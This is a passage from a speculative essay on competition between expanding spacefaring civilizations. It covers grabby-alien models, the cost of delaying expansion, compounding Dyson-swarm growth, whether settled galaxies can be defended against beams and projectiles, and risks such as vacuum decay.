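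Competition for space can matter far more than speed. In Olson's main example, where every civilization expands at 0.5c, others have already claimed about 88 percent of the universe. A civilization that starts today ends up with about 0.3 cubic billion light-years, compared with about 2,500 if it had no rivals. Expanding at half the speed of light instead of at light speed reduces what it can reach by a factor of eight, and rivals reduce that by a further factor of about 8,000. A very early civilization gets hundreds of times as much as one that starts today.

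### Grabby aliens

Hanson and colleagues tried to estimate how crowded the universe is. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls and stops others from arising there. Their model has three parameters: the rate at which such civilizations appear, the speed at which they expand and a power n. They assume that evolution must complete n very unlikely "hard steps" to produce advanced life, so the chance of success rises as the nth power of the time available. With their middle value of 6, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.

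On this view humans are suspiciously early, since many stars will far outlast the sun and give life much more time to arise. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who arises in empty space has to do so before then. Because we see no alien territories in the sky, they infer that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. If the civilizations spread slowly, we should see their territories as huge patches. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, most of those close enough to see would already have arrived, and we wouldn't be here to look.

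The model implies that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the paper's estimate of galaxy density, even 30 million is about a thousandth of the number within our horizon.

If this is right, the race between neighbours ends at alien borders, long before either reaches the horizon. A territory of that size has a radius of about 0.2 to 1.5 billion light-years. If R is set to this radius, neighbours ten light-years apart could tolerate a speed gap some 10 to 70 times larger than before, and they would have much less territory to divide.

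A civilization slightly slower than its alien rivals loses little territory to them. Suppose rivals that are 1 percent faster start at the same time and at equal distances all around a civilization. Each border ends up about half a percent closer to the civilization than it would if their speeds were equal, and the civilization loses about 1.5 percent of its territory. That is half of what a civilization with no rivals would lose from the same gap in speed. When a civilization appears matters much more. In one of Hanson and colleagues' two worked scenarios, the middle half of grabby civilizations appear over a span of six billion years, and the earliest tend to end up with the most space.

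The model gives every civilization the same speed, so it cannot show how a slower one would fare. The paper presenting the model predicts that competition will push expansion towards a common pace, and leaves open whether civilizations that meet would fight or keep a peaceful border.

### How likely such rivals are

Critics have questioned both the hard steps and the visible aliens. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the assumptions behind the hard steps and proposes that the evolution of human-like life may have been fairly predictable, though it doesn't claim to have refuted the older model. If few or none of the steps were hard, our early appearance needs less explanation, and the argument for a deadline is much weaker.

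An empty sky is also weaker evidence if expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that the grabby model assumes highly visible expansion, and argues that the model mainly limits how many expanding civilizations a given volume of space can contain, not how visible they are. Hanson and colleagues accept that if alien territories look only subtly different, we can't infer from the sky how fast they grow. In an example from Olson, alien probes travel at 0.94c and wait 800 million years before making visible changes. By today the aliens have claimed nearly 99 percent of the universe, yet they are visible from only 2.5 percent of the places that remain empty.

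*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out that a mostly full universe fits poorly with the principle that our surroundings are typical, since we see no sign of aliens nearby. But it says astronomers could test the idea by searching distant galaxies.

Kipping avoids the hard steps by leaving open the rate at which expanders appear. For expanders near the speed of light, the half-full threshold is one in a billion galaxies. At that threshold, Kipping's density of galaxies and Sandberg's formula for randomly scattered points give a typical distance of about 8 billion light-years between an expander and its nearest neighbour. At the threshold for expanders travelling at 0.1c, the distance is about 0.8 billion light-years.

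Our existence may be evidence about which rate is right, but what it implies depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. One rule, the self-indication assumption, favours universes that contain more observers. Kipping finds that this rule favours a universe about 63 percent full if expanders and observers like us arise from the same process. Civilizations would rarely arise in a much emptier universe, and would have few places left to arise in a much fuller one. Another rule, the self-sampling assumption, gives little guidance, because even an almost full universe would have some empty regions, and observers like us could exist only there.

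A simpler explanation for the empty sky is that life is extremely rare and the universe is very large. It doesn't require a deadline or an estimate of how visible aliens would be. If it is right, there may be nobody else within reach, and two neighbours here would have the full 15.4 billion light-years over which a small difference in speed could build a larger lead.

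## Early growth and the price of delay

So far both neighbours have had a fixed starting date. In practice a civilization has some choice about when to start expanding, and one that wants happy lives has more reason to wait than a pure expander. It may want to spend a thousand years working out what a happy life is before it fills galaxies with people. How much it loses by waiting depends almost entirely on whether anyone else keeps expanding in the meantime.

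### A pause with no rival

If no other civilization is competing, one that delays expansion by a year loses only the three or so galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of reach. Ord puts this at about one part in five billion of the total. The loss is 0.02 percent after a million years, 1 percent after 50 million years, and about 20 percent after a billion years. These percentages hardly change for slower ships, down to about 2 percent of the speed of light.

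Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the case for hurrying depends on the share of reachable galaxies lost to delay, which grows slowly, rather than on the absolute loss of three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. A thousand-year pause would lose about one part in five million of those galaxies. The pause would make up for that loss if it raised the civilization's chance of choosing the right goals from 50 percent to 50.00001 percent.

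Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts a different loss, the lives that unused starlight could have supported during a delay. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, a region of some ten trillion stars that includes our galaxy, and assumes that one star's resources could power 10⁴² computer operations a second. If simulating a person takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, each star could support 10²⁵ people at a time, and a century's delay would lose about 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. If each star instead supported ten billion biological humans, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

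Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than the speed of technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can realistically affect last for years or decades. If the resources stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1 percent of them, which is as bad in expectation as a 1 percent chance of never using them. Bostrom therefore considers a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of potential) worth a delay of more than ten million years. Later writers have blurred the distinction between delay and failure. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that they mostly use the phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion, not from late expansion.

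Bostrom allows one exception, for someone who thinks that only people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, matter morally. If some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from space colonization, someone with this view has to weigh speed against safety, because those people would die of old age first on a slow, safe path.

The ranking also leaves out competition. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the larger the region, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled much of it first.

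### A pause with a rival

A civilization that starts h years later than an equally fast rival D light-years away loses about h/2D of the reachable universe, by the earlier conversion from lead time to territory. The table shows this loss for a thousand-year pause that the rival does not join.

| Distance to the rival | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.00002% | 3,000 to 4,000 |
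| 1 billion light-years | 0.00005% | 10,000 |
| 2.5 million light-years | 0.02% | 4 million |
| 100,000 light-years | 0.5% | 100 million |
| 10 light-years | about 50% | 10 billion |

In the last row, the pausing civilization keeps only its own system and loses the rest of its half. Even if the rival is in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, a civilization that pauses loses about a thousand times as much to the rival as to cosmic expansion.

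Bostrom's ranking no longer holds automatically in the last case. With a rival ten light-years away, one year of delay cuts a civilization's share from 50 percent to 45 percent. If the civilization had an 80 percent chance of surviving long enough to expand, a year spent on safety would have to raise that chance to 89 percent to make up for the smaller share.

### Growth inside one solar system

In the table, the only effect of a pause is a later launch. This is fair for a civilization that already has all the energy it needs. A younger one still has to build its energy supply, and it loses more by pausing because growth compounds.

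In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, that supply is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines mine Mercury and turn the rock into collectors, which power more mining. The machines use up the planet in 31 years and extract 99 percent of the material in the last four, so the total mined roughly triples each year during those four years.

Suppose two groups in the same solar system start from equal seeds, triple their collectors every year and stop when the material runs out. After four years the first group has about 80 times the collector area it began with. If its seed cost $500 million, a newcomer at that point would have to spend about $40 billion to draw level. With a lead of h years, the first group ends up with a share of

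$$\frac{3^h}{1+3^h}$$

A one-month lead gives the leader 52 percent of the swarm, and a one-year lead gives it 75 percent. With a lead of a year and a half, it has about five times its rival's energy, and with a four-year lead it has 99 percent of the swarm. The formula for these shares does not include the speed of light or the number of galaxies.

A group could take control of a civilization's future at any of three scales. At the first, it dominates its planet, perhaps with the most capable AI or with factories that copy themselves. At the second, it dominates its star by building a swarm, and at the third, it dominates the galaxy by reaching most of the other stars first. Ord estimates the available power at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts for the sunlight that reaches Earth, 4 × 10²⁶ for the Sun and 4 × 10³⁷ for the Milky Way. A swarm that was a thousandth complete would already intercept about 30 billion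 times as much power as humanity now controls, and if it tripled in size every year, it would be complete in just over six years.

Whoever wins on one scale can probably prevent a contest on the next. A group that skipped the swarm and went straight to Alpha Centauri would have to launch with far less energy, and the swarm's owner could interfere with any laser pushing its probe. But if several groups share the Sun, each would find it much harder to win on the third scale, because they can all launch at high speed and the stars are numerous and far apart. So the outcome may depend mostly on what happens before anyone leaves the solar system.

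The growth rate is very uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for turning mined material into working collectors, but automated factories may be much faster. A colony of a million tons that doubled every month would reach the mass of Mercury in about four years, and a group with a one-year lead would then be 4,096 times larger than its rival. But waste heat or a shortage of some material needed for computers or thrusters could slow growth. A first mover's lead might also be less secure than the formula implies, because a later group could put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade the ones behind.

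Another objection is that growth on Earth would decide the outcome first. Machines that can copy themselves in space can presumably do so on the ground, so the groups that own them would already be racing, and none would let a rival get a year ahead. A weaker group might still get that far ahead by putting all its resources into space while the others invested at home, or by claiming that its early collectors were there to power an asteroid mine. I expect leads of several years to be rare among groups that are all trying to grow, but a group that stops on purpose could still fall that far behind.

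### Whether the leader keeps its lead

Whether growth on Earth could itself produce a permanent winner is the subject of Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). It considers what happens after AI can do all human work, mental and physical. Output can then buy more labour, which produces more output, so growth may speed up over time, though most economists do not expect a large acceleration. In the simplest version, a country that starts with output Y₀ has, at time t,

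$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where k sets the strength of the feedback. Larger economies grow faster under this rule. If one country starts with 60 percent of world output and everyone else forms a single bloc with 40, the country has 86 percent by the time it has grown tenfold, and 98 percent by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

This requires the leader to begin with more than half of world output. If it has less, the others can trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, but Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A more serious problem is that followers can copy inventions more cheaply than the leader can make them. Forethought tentatively thinks the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter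 on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks this overrates copying, because leaks and spying happen at a human pace and would not speed up a hundredfold just because the leader's progress did.

Resources in space could make such a lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90 percent of world output, entirely because its technology is ahead. Eventually it runs out of things to invent and the others catch up. But if it claimed 90 percent of the solar system while it was ahead, it keeps that share after they catch up.

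An early lead does not necessarily grow. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates a leading and a following economy under thousands of different assumptions. The lead either erodes through imitation and slow investment or, if feedback is strong enough, compounds even from a modest start. One example starts with a six-month head start and AI workers no more productive than people. On their own, the leads in technology, use and hardware would each shrink by roughly a fifth every year. The gap widens anyway, because using the technology improves it and improving it encourages more use. Many of the inputs have no historical precedent, so the model is better evidence that both outcomes are possible than of which is likely. In the simulations, a follower also gains much more by acting while the gap is small.

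Our two neighbours have mature technology, so neither can pull ahead by inventing something or catch up by copying. Each also has its own star, so a neighbour that builds its swarm late eventually gets as much power as the other, and its loss is then only that of a late launch. Compounding is most dangerous inside a civilization. If most of its members stopped to reflect for ten years while a faction of pure expanders kept tripling every year from an equal start, the majority would end up with about one part in 59,000 of the star's output.

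None of the limits on a pure expander from earlier sections would help the majority. Near the speed of light, extra energy adds little speed, but that matters only once somebody has enough energy to approach that speed. The stock of galaxies runs out billions of years later. The Sun's output limits growth within the solar system, but somebody will already own the solar collectors by the time growth reaches that limit.

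### When leaving later means arriving sooner

By Sandberg's earlier rule, a group racing to expand should delay launching while its probes are still getting faster, as long as the extra speed saves more time than the wait takes. Alpha Centauri is about 4.2 light-years away, so a probe takes 42 years to get there at 0.1c and 21 years at 0.2c. The group should therefore wait up to 21 years for the faster probe. Over 100,000 light-years, it should wait up to almost 99,000 years to go from 0.5c to 0.99c.

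While a swarm is growing, a short wait before launch can save far more time than it takes. One year of growth triples the launch energy, which raises a probe's Lorentz factor from 12 to 34 and saves three million years of travel over a billion light-years. A group aiming at distant galaxies should therefore keep building until its probes can reach the top speed that dust and heat allow. After that, waiting only delays their arrival.

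Sandberg applies the same rule to rivals whose technology is still improving. Each may do best to wait until its technology can't improve any further before launching. But if both wait, the group with more resources wins every target, so the weaker one has a motive to leave early and in secret. The launch has to stay secret for a long time. A probe travelling at 0.5c takes 2,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light-years away, and a rival with 0.99c probes could discover the launch 980 years later and still get there first.

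### Ways to reflect without losing the race

The simplest remedy is to keep growing while thinking. The civilization builds its swarm at full speed but leaves most of the energy uncommitted, again deferring both the use of its resources and the decision about what to use them for. Waiting might even be an advantage. According to Sandberg, most of the value of resources lies in using them in the far future, and using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰, because computing takes less energy as the universe cools. Ord also expects that most computing could take place, and most lives could be lived, after the galaxies have drifted out of contact.

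Growing first is risky if the civilization does not trust itself with the results. It would give control of a star's energy output to institutions that had not yet decided on their purpose, and a faction could seize the swarm while everyone else was still debating.

Alternatively, all the rivals could agree to pause. They would lose almost nothing if everyone complied, but the agreement would be fragile because growth compounds, so a cheat could turn a small seed into a large lead given some time. Cheating could also be hard to detect, since thin collectors are nearly invisible edge-on and the Sun hides anything on the far side of the system from observers on Earth.

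The others can protect themselves by keeping idle factories with more capacity than a hidden seed could reach before they noticed it. If a seed triples every year and stays hidden for four years, it grows 81-fold, so a reserve of a hundred seeds would let the others restart with a lead. Between neighbours ten light-years apart, news of cheating takes at least ten years to arrive, by which time the seed has grown 59,000-fold. A pause is therefore much easier to police within one system than between two. A pure expander would not agree to a pause in either case.

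The signed orders described earlier, which travel at the speed of light, would also let a civilization launch its probes first and decide later what they are for. Sandberg's rule gives the time it could take to decide. If the probes fly at 0.99c, orders sent a thousand years later would still arrive first at any target more than about 100,000 light-years away, which includes practically every other galaxy. Probes sent to closer targets would land, claim them and wait at most a thousand years for orders.

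For most of the reachable universe, the home civilization could not base such orders on anything the probes found there. Ord calculates that a traveller at the speed of light can return home only from within half the radius of the affectable universe, and the same limit applies if the traveller sends back a message instead. That inner region contains only an eighth of the galaxies. The home civilization could send its conclusions about happiness to the rest, but it would never learn the results.

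Launching first also doesn't suit every question a civilization might want to think about. If it is still deciding whether anyone should settle other galaxies, launching largely makes that decision. If it is unsure whether its probes will obey later orders, it needs to test them before they leave, and how long it can spend on testing depends on how far away its nearest rival is. If the rival is ten light-years away, a year of testing justifies the delay only if it makes the probes at least a ninth more likely to work as intended, but an improvement of one part in 100,000 would be enough if the rival is on the far side of the Milky Way.

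## Whether settled territory can be held

Sending probes to claim galaxies and wait for orders works only if nobody takes those galaxies in the meantime. Deferral has the same weakness. A civilization that keeps pace with a pure expander and then stops to build homes has a neighbour with just as much territory, all of it devoted to further expansion. While empty galaxies remain, the pure expander has easier targets. Once they are all claimed, it can expand only by taking territory from others.

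Sandberg assumed that nobody could profitably seize a settled system. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a detailed case for this in November 2025, which Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, presented in a 2026 video. Millidge analyzes a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda. Each side controls every star in its galaxy and has nothing left to invent. Millidge concludes that a well-prepared defender can hold out using far fewer resources than the attacker, so an attacker interested in resources would lose more than it gained. Some of the numbers need correcting, and the conclusion depends on how the defender lives.

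### Beams

A laser gives no warning, because the first light to reach the target is the beam itself. Wiblin describes the collectors around many stars firing together and delivering 10³⁵ watts to one planet-sized target, which is about a quarter of a percent of Ord's figure for the power of the Milky Way. Wiblin says this would destroy the Earth in a few microseconds. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2.2 × 10³² joules, so it would take about two milliseconds, which is still too short for anyone living there to react.

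The width of the beam matters more. All light spreads as it travels, and a beam makes a spot with a radius of about

$$r = 1.22\,\frac{\lambda L}{D}$$

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the aperture, meaning the width of the mirror or array that sends the beam. Millidge imagines apertures thousands of kilometres wide and spots of a few hundred kilometres. But an aperture of 1,000 km, using infrared light with a wavelength of one micron, makes a spot with a radius of 29 million km at the distance of Andromeda. Shrinking that radius to 100 km takes an aperture of about 290 million km, nearly the width of the Earth's orbit.

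An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises the same objection, though the apertures it says are needed are hundreds or thousands of times larger than its own formula gives. A swarm of collectors around a star could be as wide as the Earth's orbit, but to act as a single aperture, its mirrors would have to fill most of the circle and stay aligned to a fraction of a micron across its full width. A telescope can be a sparse network of small mirrors, but a laser array that fills only 1 percent of its aperture puts only about 1 percent of its energy into the central spot. This shifts the balance towards the defender, because an attacker needs a precise weapon the size of a planet's orbit, whereas Millidge supposed that ordinary civilian equipment would do.

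The critique also objects that light is too slow to synchronise a weapon spread across a galaxy. This objection is weaker, because the stars don't have to work as one aperture. Their separate beams can converge on the same place by following a timetable that reached every star thousands of years earlier.

Even a perfect beam can miss. When it arrives, the attacker's information about the target is five million years old, because light from the target had to reach the attacker before the beam could travel back. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after that long, but a habitat with an engine may not. If the habitat changes its speed by one metre per second just after that light leaves it, then, ignoring gravity, it ends up about a thousand times as far from its expected position as the Earth is from the Sun.

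Wiblin therefore advises the defender to leave the stars, draw off their hydrogen, and divide it among billions of fusion-powered habitats that keep changing their orbits at random. Millidge describes attacking such a civilization as "like trying to punch holes in a fog".

### Projectiles and invasion fleets

A projectile launched at close to the speed of light can carry sensors and steer, so it can find a moving habitat as it approaches. But because it travels slower than light, the defender has time to react. Over 2.5 million light-years, a projectile at 0.9c arrives about 278,000 years after the light from its launch. Wiblin puts this warning time at 250,000 years. A faster projectile gives much less warning, about 25,000 years at 0.99c and 125 years at a Lorentz factor of 100. These are upper limits, since the defender may miss the launch. If the first light the defender detects left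 a 0.9c projectile when it was one light-hour away, the defender has less than seven minutes.

The defender only has to make a projectile miss, not destroy it. A sideways push of three millimetres per second, given when a 0.9c projectile is a light-year away, moves it 100 km off course by the time it arrives. A laser can do this by boiling material off one side, and can also blind the projectile's sensors. The critique's objection is that a late push takes a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules to deflect a million-ton projectile from one light-hour away. But launching that projectile at 0.9c takes over 10²⁶ joules, so even on the critique's own figure the defender uses only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

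An attacker could respond with decoys, or with projectiles that split into swarms and swerve at random. The defender could scatter dust, already a hazard to any fast probe, along the likely routes. The outcome is hard to predict in detail, but the defender's lasers can use the energy of a whole galaxy, while a projectile is limited to the fuel it carries.

Invasion ships have to stop at their destination. A ship that brakes with a rocket must point its exhaust toward the defenders for thousands of years, which makes a surprise attack difficult. It also has to carry the fuel for braking, so launching it takes much more energy than launching a projectile. A magnetic sail would save the fuel, according to the critique, but it also gives off radiation during braking that a defender could see. The ships then arrive without supplies in a galaxy where the defenders have been building for millions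 of years.

The main danger from an invasion is that a single self-replicating probe gets through and starts building unseen. If it grew as fast as the solar collectors in the previous section, it could become a serious threat within a decade or two. The defender therefore has to watch every rock in its territory, even while an attacker bombards its sensors. Forethought's proposed enforcers inside each colony would need similar surveillance, so one system might serve both purposes.

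### Burning away the fog

Dispersal protects the defender only if the attacker lacks the energy to burn everything. Suppose destroying a habitat takes 10¹⁰ joules per square metre, enough to vaporise about 16 cm of iron. Sweeping the face of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across with that much energy per square metre would take about 7 × 10⁵¹ joules, whatever the width of the beam, which is as much energy as the Milky Way emits in starlight over five and a half million years.

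A galactic civilization could easily supply this much energy. It is less than a thousandth of what the galaxy's stars would give off in ten billion years, and less than a millionth of the energy in the galaxy's ordinary matter, which mature technology can release. An attacker that could clear a galaxy with this much energy would gain far more than it used. Moving about at random is not enough to protect a defender from such an attacker.

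Shields are a better answer, because the defender has to shield only its habitats, while the attacker has to burn with the same intensity everywhere a habitat might be. Behind 250 km of iron, habitats would survive any sweep that used less than all the mass-energy of the attacker's galaxy. For a billion habitats, each exposing a face 10 km by 10 km, the iron would weigh about as much as 33 Earths. The estimate is crude because an attacker with good information would skip empty regions, while habitats could drift into regions already swept, but the shields would need vastly less mass than the attack.

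A defender has less of an advantage if it uses energy quickly. A civilization that used all of its galaxy's starlight as it was emitted would need nearly 10³⁵ square metres of surface to radiate the waste heat at room temperature. That is about a billion billion times the area of those shields, and no galaxy has enough iron to cover it. According to the critique, scattered habitats give off as much heat as concentrated ones if they use as much energy. In the discussion under Carlsmith's talk, one commenter calls this kind of problem a major argument against the idea that defence takes few resources. The most efficient structures in space may be easy to damage and too large to dodge, so that a civilization could defend itself only by giving them up.

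A patient civilization could also defer building for much longer, living quietly until cosmic expansion has cut the groups of galaxies off from one another in about 150 billion years. After that, no outsider could reach it, and it could build whatever it liked. It would do well to take its brighter stars apart before the wait, because otherwise those like the Sun will burn out before it ends, leaving mainly dim red dwarfs.

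Dispersal also slows any thinking that spans several habitats. A billion habitats spread evenly through the Milky Way's disc would be about 20 light-years apart, so a question to the nearest neighbour would take 40 years to answer. That delay would be a serious loss for a civilization that wanted one enormous mind, but it matters less to one that wants many happy people, who can be happy without hearing from the next habitat. Millidge suggests that a dense settlement could shelter behind a black hole if its inhabitants knew the enemy's direction. But black holes bend passing light inwards, and the critique notes that this can focus a beam on whatever is behind them.

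### Burning the prize

A defender can also make conquest worthless with a scorched-earth tactic, which is Sandberg's reason for treating claimed resources as safe. A civilization that can turn matter into energy can waste its resources rather than let an invader have them. The invader then uses more resources than it gains, even if the attack required few.

Sandberg allows an exception for invaders that want something besides resources. Whether a pure expander is an exception depends on what it wants. If it wants to use up the galaxy itself, a burnt one is worthless to it, so the defender's threat to burn the galaxy works. If it only wants the widest possible borders, a burnt galaxy still counts as territory. If it wants matter used up, whoever does it, burning the galaxy gives it what it wants.

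The threat also has to be believable. A civilization whose galaxies are full of happy people would be threatening to kill them, and a rival might reasonably doubt that it would follow through. It could hand the decision to a machine that nobody can overrule, but then a false alarm could destroy a galaxy. A paperclip civilization can make the same threat more easily because it would lose only paperclips. Anything an owner burns this way counts under X in the account of competitive cost, so the tactic keeps losses low only if nobody has to use it.

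### What defence would cost

Wiblin argues that few resources would be wasted, because an attacker would lose more in a war than it could gain. Even a paperclip maximiser, he says, would end up with more paperclips by not attacking. This reasoning holds for rivals who want to keep what they have. He makes an exception for an attacker that values the other side's destruction for its own sake, but a pure expander with nowhere left to expand is nearly as dangerous, because it has the resources of half the universe and no better use for them.

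So the defender has to plan for a rival that spends everything. Let H be the rival's share of the reachable universe, and suppose that each unit of resources spent on defence cancels k units spent on attack. The share that goes to defence, D in the earlier account, is then

$$D = \frac{H}{k}$$

With an even split, H is 0.5. If defence takes a tenth of the resources that attack does, D is 0.05, which is a tenth of what the defender owns. If it takes a hundredth, D is 0.005. If it takes half, D is 0.25, and the defender uses half of its galaxies for weapons. A small advantage for the defender would therefore deter the paperclip civilization from attacking, but the defender needs a large advantage to hold off a pure expander without losing much.

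The figures for shields and deflection suggest a k in the thousands or more between galaxies. If k is a thousand, weapons would take 0.05 percent of all resources, but dispersal may take far more. If living in scattered habitats wastes a tenth of the defender's resources, D rises by another 0.05. Nobody has a good estimate of that waste, and it could be close to zero for a civilization that would have lived slowly anyway.

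A pure expander could also combine the forces of many galaxies to attack one, and no single galaxy could withstand that. But if the expander uses up a hundred galaxies for each one it takes, using up its entire half of the universe would win it only 0.5 percent of the total. The defender would still keep nearly all of its half.

If defence takes so few resources, the division of territory lasts. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) addresses the common objection that the effects of present actions will disappear over long enough periods. A border between galaxies that nobody can gain by crossing would be an exception. Wiblin concludes that the initial land grab decides almost everything, and estimates that it lasts a few million years. That is long enough to settle the nearest galaxies, but the most distant ones take billions of years to reach.

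### War at close range

Distance gives the defender most of its advantages, and the two neighbours start ten light-years apart instead of 2.5 million. The table shows how those advantages shrink at the shorter distance. It ignores the expansion of the universe.

| Distance | Spot radius of a beam from a 1,000 km aperture | Age of the attacker's information on impact | Warning of a 0.9c projectile | Warning of a 0.99c projectile |
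|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 115 km | 20 years | 13 months | 5 weeks |
| 100,000 light-years | 1.2 million km | 200,000 years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 29 million km | 5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

At ten light-years, a 1,000 km mirror makes the kind of spot that Millidge imagined between galaxies. A habitat that changes its speed by one metre per second drifts only about 630,000 km before the beam arrives, less than twice the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Millidge accepts that attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, with only a small edge for the defender. Sandberg similarly argued in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that spreading out makes a civilization hard to hit, but that around a single planet everything is close together, and lasers, missiles and debris are dangerous.

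Neighbouring civilizations may remain neighbours as they expand into the universe. If their probes are equally fast and reach the same galaxies within a few years of each other, the civilizations will split nearly every galaxy between them, creating billions of borders between neighbouring stars instead of one border in empty space. Millidge expects short wars early in a shared galaxy's history to decide who keeps it. The happy civilization would have to fight those wars just when, under deferral, it could stop racing and start building homes. An agreement to divide the galaxies in advance would prevent these wars, but it wouldn't work with a pure expander.

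The most dangerous time is before either neighbour has dispersed. In *Colder Wars*, Gwern Branwen argues that war between star systems would favour whoever strikes first. Branwen compares it to the early nuclear age, when a first strike was tempting because an attack could come from anywhere, with little warning, and would be devastating and unstoppable. Branwen thinks all four problems would be worse in space. An attacker could throw comets at a planet, either from the target's own outer solar system or from another star. Launching one the size of Halley's Comet at half the speed of light would take only about two hours of the Sun's energy output.

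Branwen also doubts that the threat of retaliation would keep the peace. A country that suffers a nuclear attack can usually work out who did it from satellite tracking or the isotopes in the fallout. A comet from the victim's own outer system carries no such signature, and an attacker could steal one from a third party's system to frame them. This is less of a problem with only two civilizations in reach, since the victim can guess who attacked, but it becomes serious if either side has factions or if undetected aliens may be nearby.

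*Colder Wars* also gives the case for the defender. A planet has oceans to absorb heat and rock to hide under, and telescopes can spot a fleet from far away. Branwen thinks an armed comet could have some of the same strengths, and is not sure which side would have the advantage. But the essay mostly discusses stopping such a comet shortly before impact. A comet spotted a light-year away would need a sideways push of only about 0.1 metres per second to miss the Earth, although it could use its own motors to correct its course.

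Branwen and Millidge disagree less than it seems, because Branwen considers attacks on civilizations that live on planets, while Millidge considers attacks on those that have left. Both think that anything on a predictable orbit is in great danger. Whichever of the two neighbours disperses first could therefore strike the other while it still lives around one star. T would then be close to a half, however fast the loser's probes were. A happy civilization has reason to put shielded, moving backups in deep space before it does almost anything else, and these would need only a tiny part of one star system's hydrogen and iron.

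### Destruction that takes no territory

When defence takes few resources, territory is hard to take, but someone might still be able to destroy it. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay. *Destroying the universe*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains vacuum decay and discusses whether anyone could cause it.

Physicists define the vacuum as the lowest-energy state of empty space. But the state we live in may only be lower than the states close to it, like a lake in a hollow halfway up a mountain. Physicists call this a false vacuum. It can last far longer than the present age of the universe and then give way to a lower state, starting from a tiny bubble. Forming the bubble's surface takes energy, and converting its inside to the lower state releases energy, so small bubbles vanish and those above a critical size keep growing.

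A bubble of the new vacuum would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Chemistry would be impossible inside. The post cites a 1980 calculation by Coleman and De Luccia that the space inside would probably collapse, so nothing else could live there later. Neither shields nor random movement would help. Nearly all the defences so far rely on making attacks less accurate or making them require more resources, but here a single successful attempt anywhere would be enough.

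The post puts the chance that we live in a false vacuum at about 90 percent, but the chance that an advanced civilization could deliberately trigger its decay at only 25 percent. The 25 percent combines a 10 percent chance of doing it through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, with a 16 percent chance of doing it through poorly understood effects of quantum gravity. The next few generations of particle colliders are safe, because the universe has survived cosmic ray collisions at far higher energies than any machine on Earth can produce. According to the post, deliberately triggering decay is very unlikely even with the resources of the whole solar system. If it took the resources of a whole galaxy, a reckless actor would need only one of the 20 billion galaxies within reach.

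Cosmic expansion would save some of the others. In the post's model, colonists spread at the speed of light, and some of the galaxies they settle trigger decay on arrival. Because space is expanding, each bubble has a limited reach. Let r be a galaxy's distance from home as a fraction of the distance to the horizon, and λ the expected number of triggers in the whole reachable universe. The galaxy's chance of surviving is

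$$P(r) = e^{-\lambda(1-r^2)/8}$$

This is lowest at home and rises to 1 at the horizon, because a bubble that starts behind the frontier never catches up with it.

| Expected number of triggers | Share of galaxies that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% |

A single trigger of vacuum decay does little damage on average. Most galaxies are far from home, so the typical trigger happens far away and late, when the decay has little time left to spread. Slower colonists do much worse if decay is common, because the bubbles overtake them. If each trigger comes 100,000 years after settlement, colonists would have to travel no more than about six millionths slower than light to keep the outermost galaxies out of the bubbles' reach.

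In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that such risks add up as a civilization spreads. Besides vacuum decay, Stone lists self-replicating machines and strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact. A galaxy could contain hundreds of thousands of independent groups. If each of 100,000 groups has a one in 100,000 chance of ever setting off such a disaster, the chance that none does is 37 percent. If each has a one in 10,000 chance, the chance that none does falls to about one in 20,000. Stone concludes that a very demanding system of government would have to cover every settlement, and may have to be in place before the first ship leaves.

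One reply to Stone is that most of these disasters either can be defended against, as self-replicating machines can, or depend on doubtful physics. Each group's chance of causing a disaster may also not be independent of the others'. For example, if no one can trigger vacuum decay, a hundred thousand groups are as safe from it as one. In a static universe, a bubble of vacuum decay would eventually catch even probes flying apart at nearly twice the speed of light, because each probe is still slower than light. Another commenter overlooks this in suggesting that such probes would be safe from each other's disasters, but also points out that cosmic expansion will separate the groups of galaxies, which protects some of them.

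Easy defence makes Stone's problem harder, because if nobody can conquer a settled galaxy, nobody can stop its owner from running dangerous experiments. *Vacuum Decay*, the write-up of an expert survey, notes that vacuum decay might come from research whose risks some people accepted and others did not. It might also be deliberate, as a last defence, a threat to gain supremacy or an attempt to end enormous suffering.

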